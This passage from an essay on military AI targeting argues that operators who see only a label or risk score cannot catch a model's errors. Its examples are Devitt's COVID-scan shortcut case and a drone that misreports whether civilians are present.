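The figures are invented, but the reason they differ is real. In the last column, the same operator has more information. An army that wants confirmation to catch faulty data should therefore fund separate sources and the time to consult them, as well as people. It could also ask operators to name the object before they see the software's label, so that the label doesn't influence them.

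Devitt (2022) uses a medical example to show what an operator can miss. Developers trained a model to predict serious COVID-19 from scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. Sicker patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to predict risk from their position. A doctor who saw the scan might notice this, but one who saw only a risk score could not. Similarly, a targeting officer who receives only a label and a percentage could not notice this kind of error.

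Devitt argues that people who can't critically examine a system's output are not informed enough to be responsible for the decision, even if the procedure formally includes them. An army could blame an operator for confirming a target when the operator had no way to find the mistake. Holland Michel describes the same problem with a drone that wrongly reports that an area probably contains no civilians. Soldiers acting on the report wouldn't know it was faulty, and in a fast-moving battle they might have no time to check.
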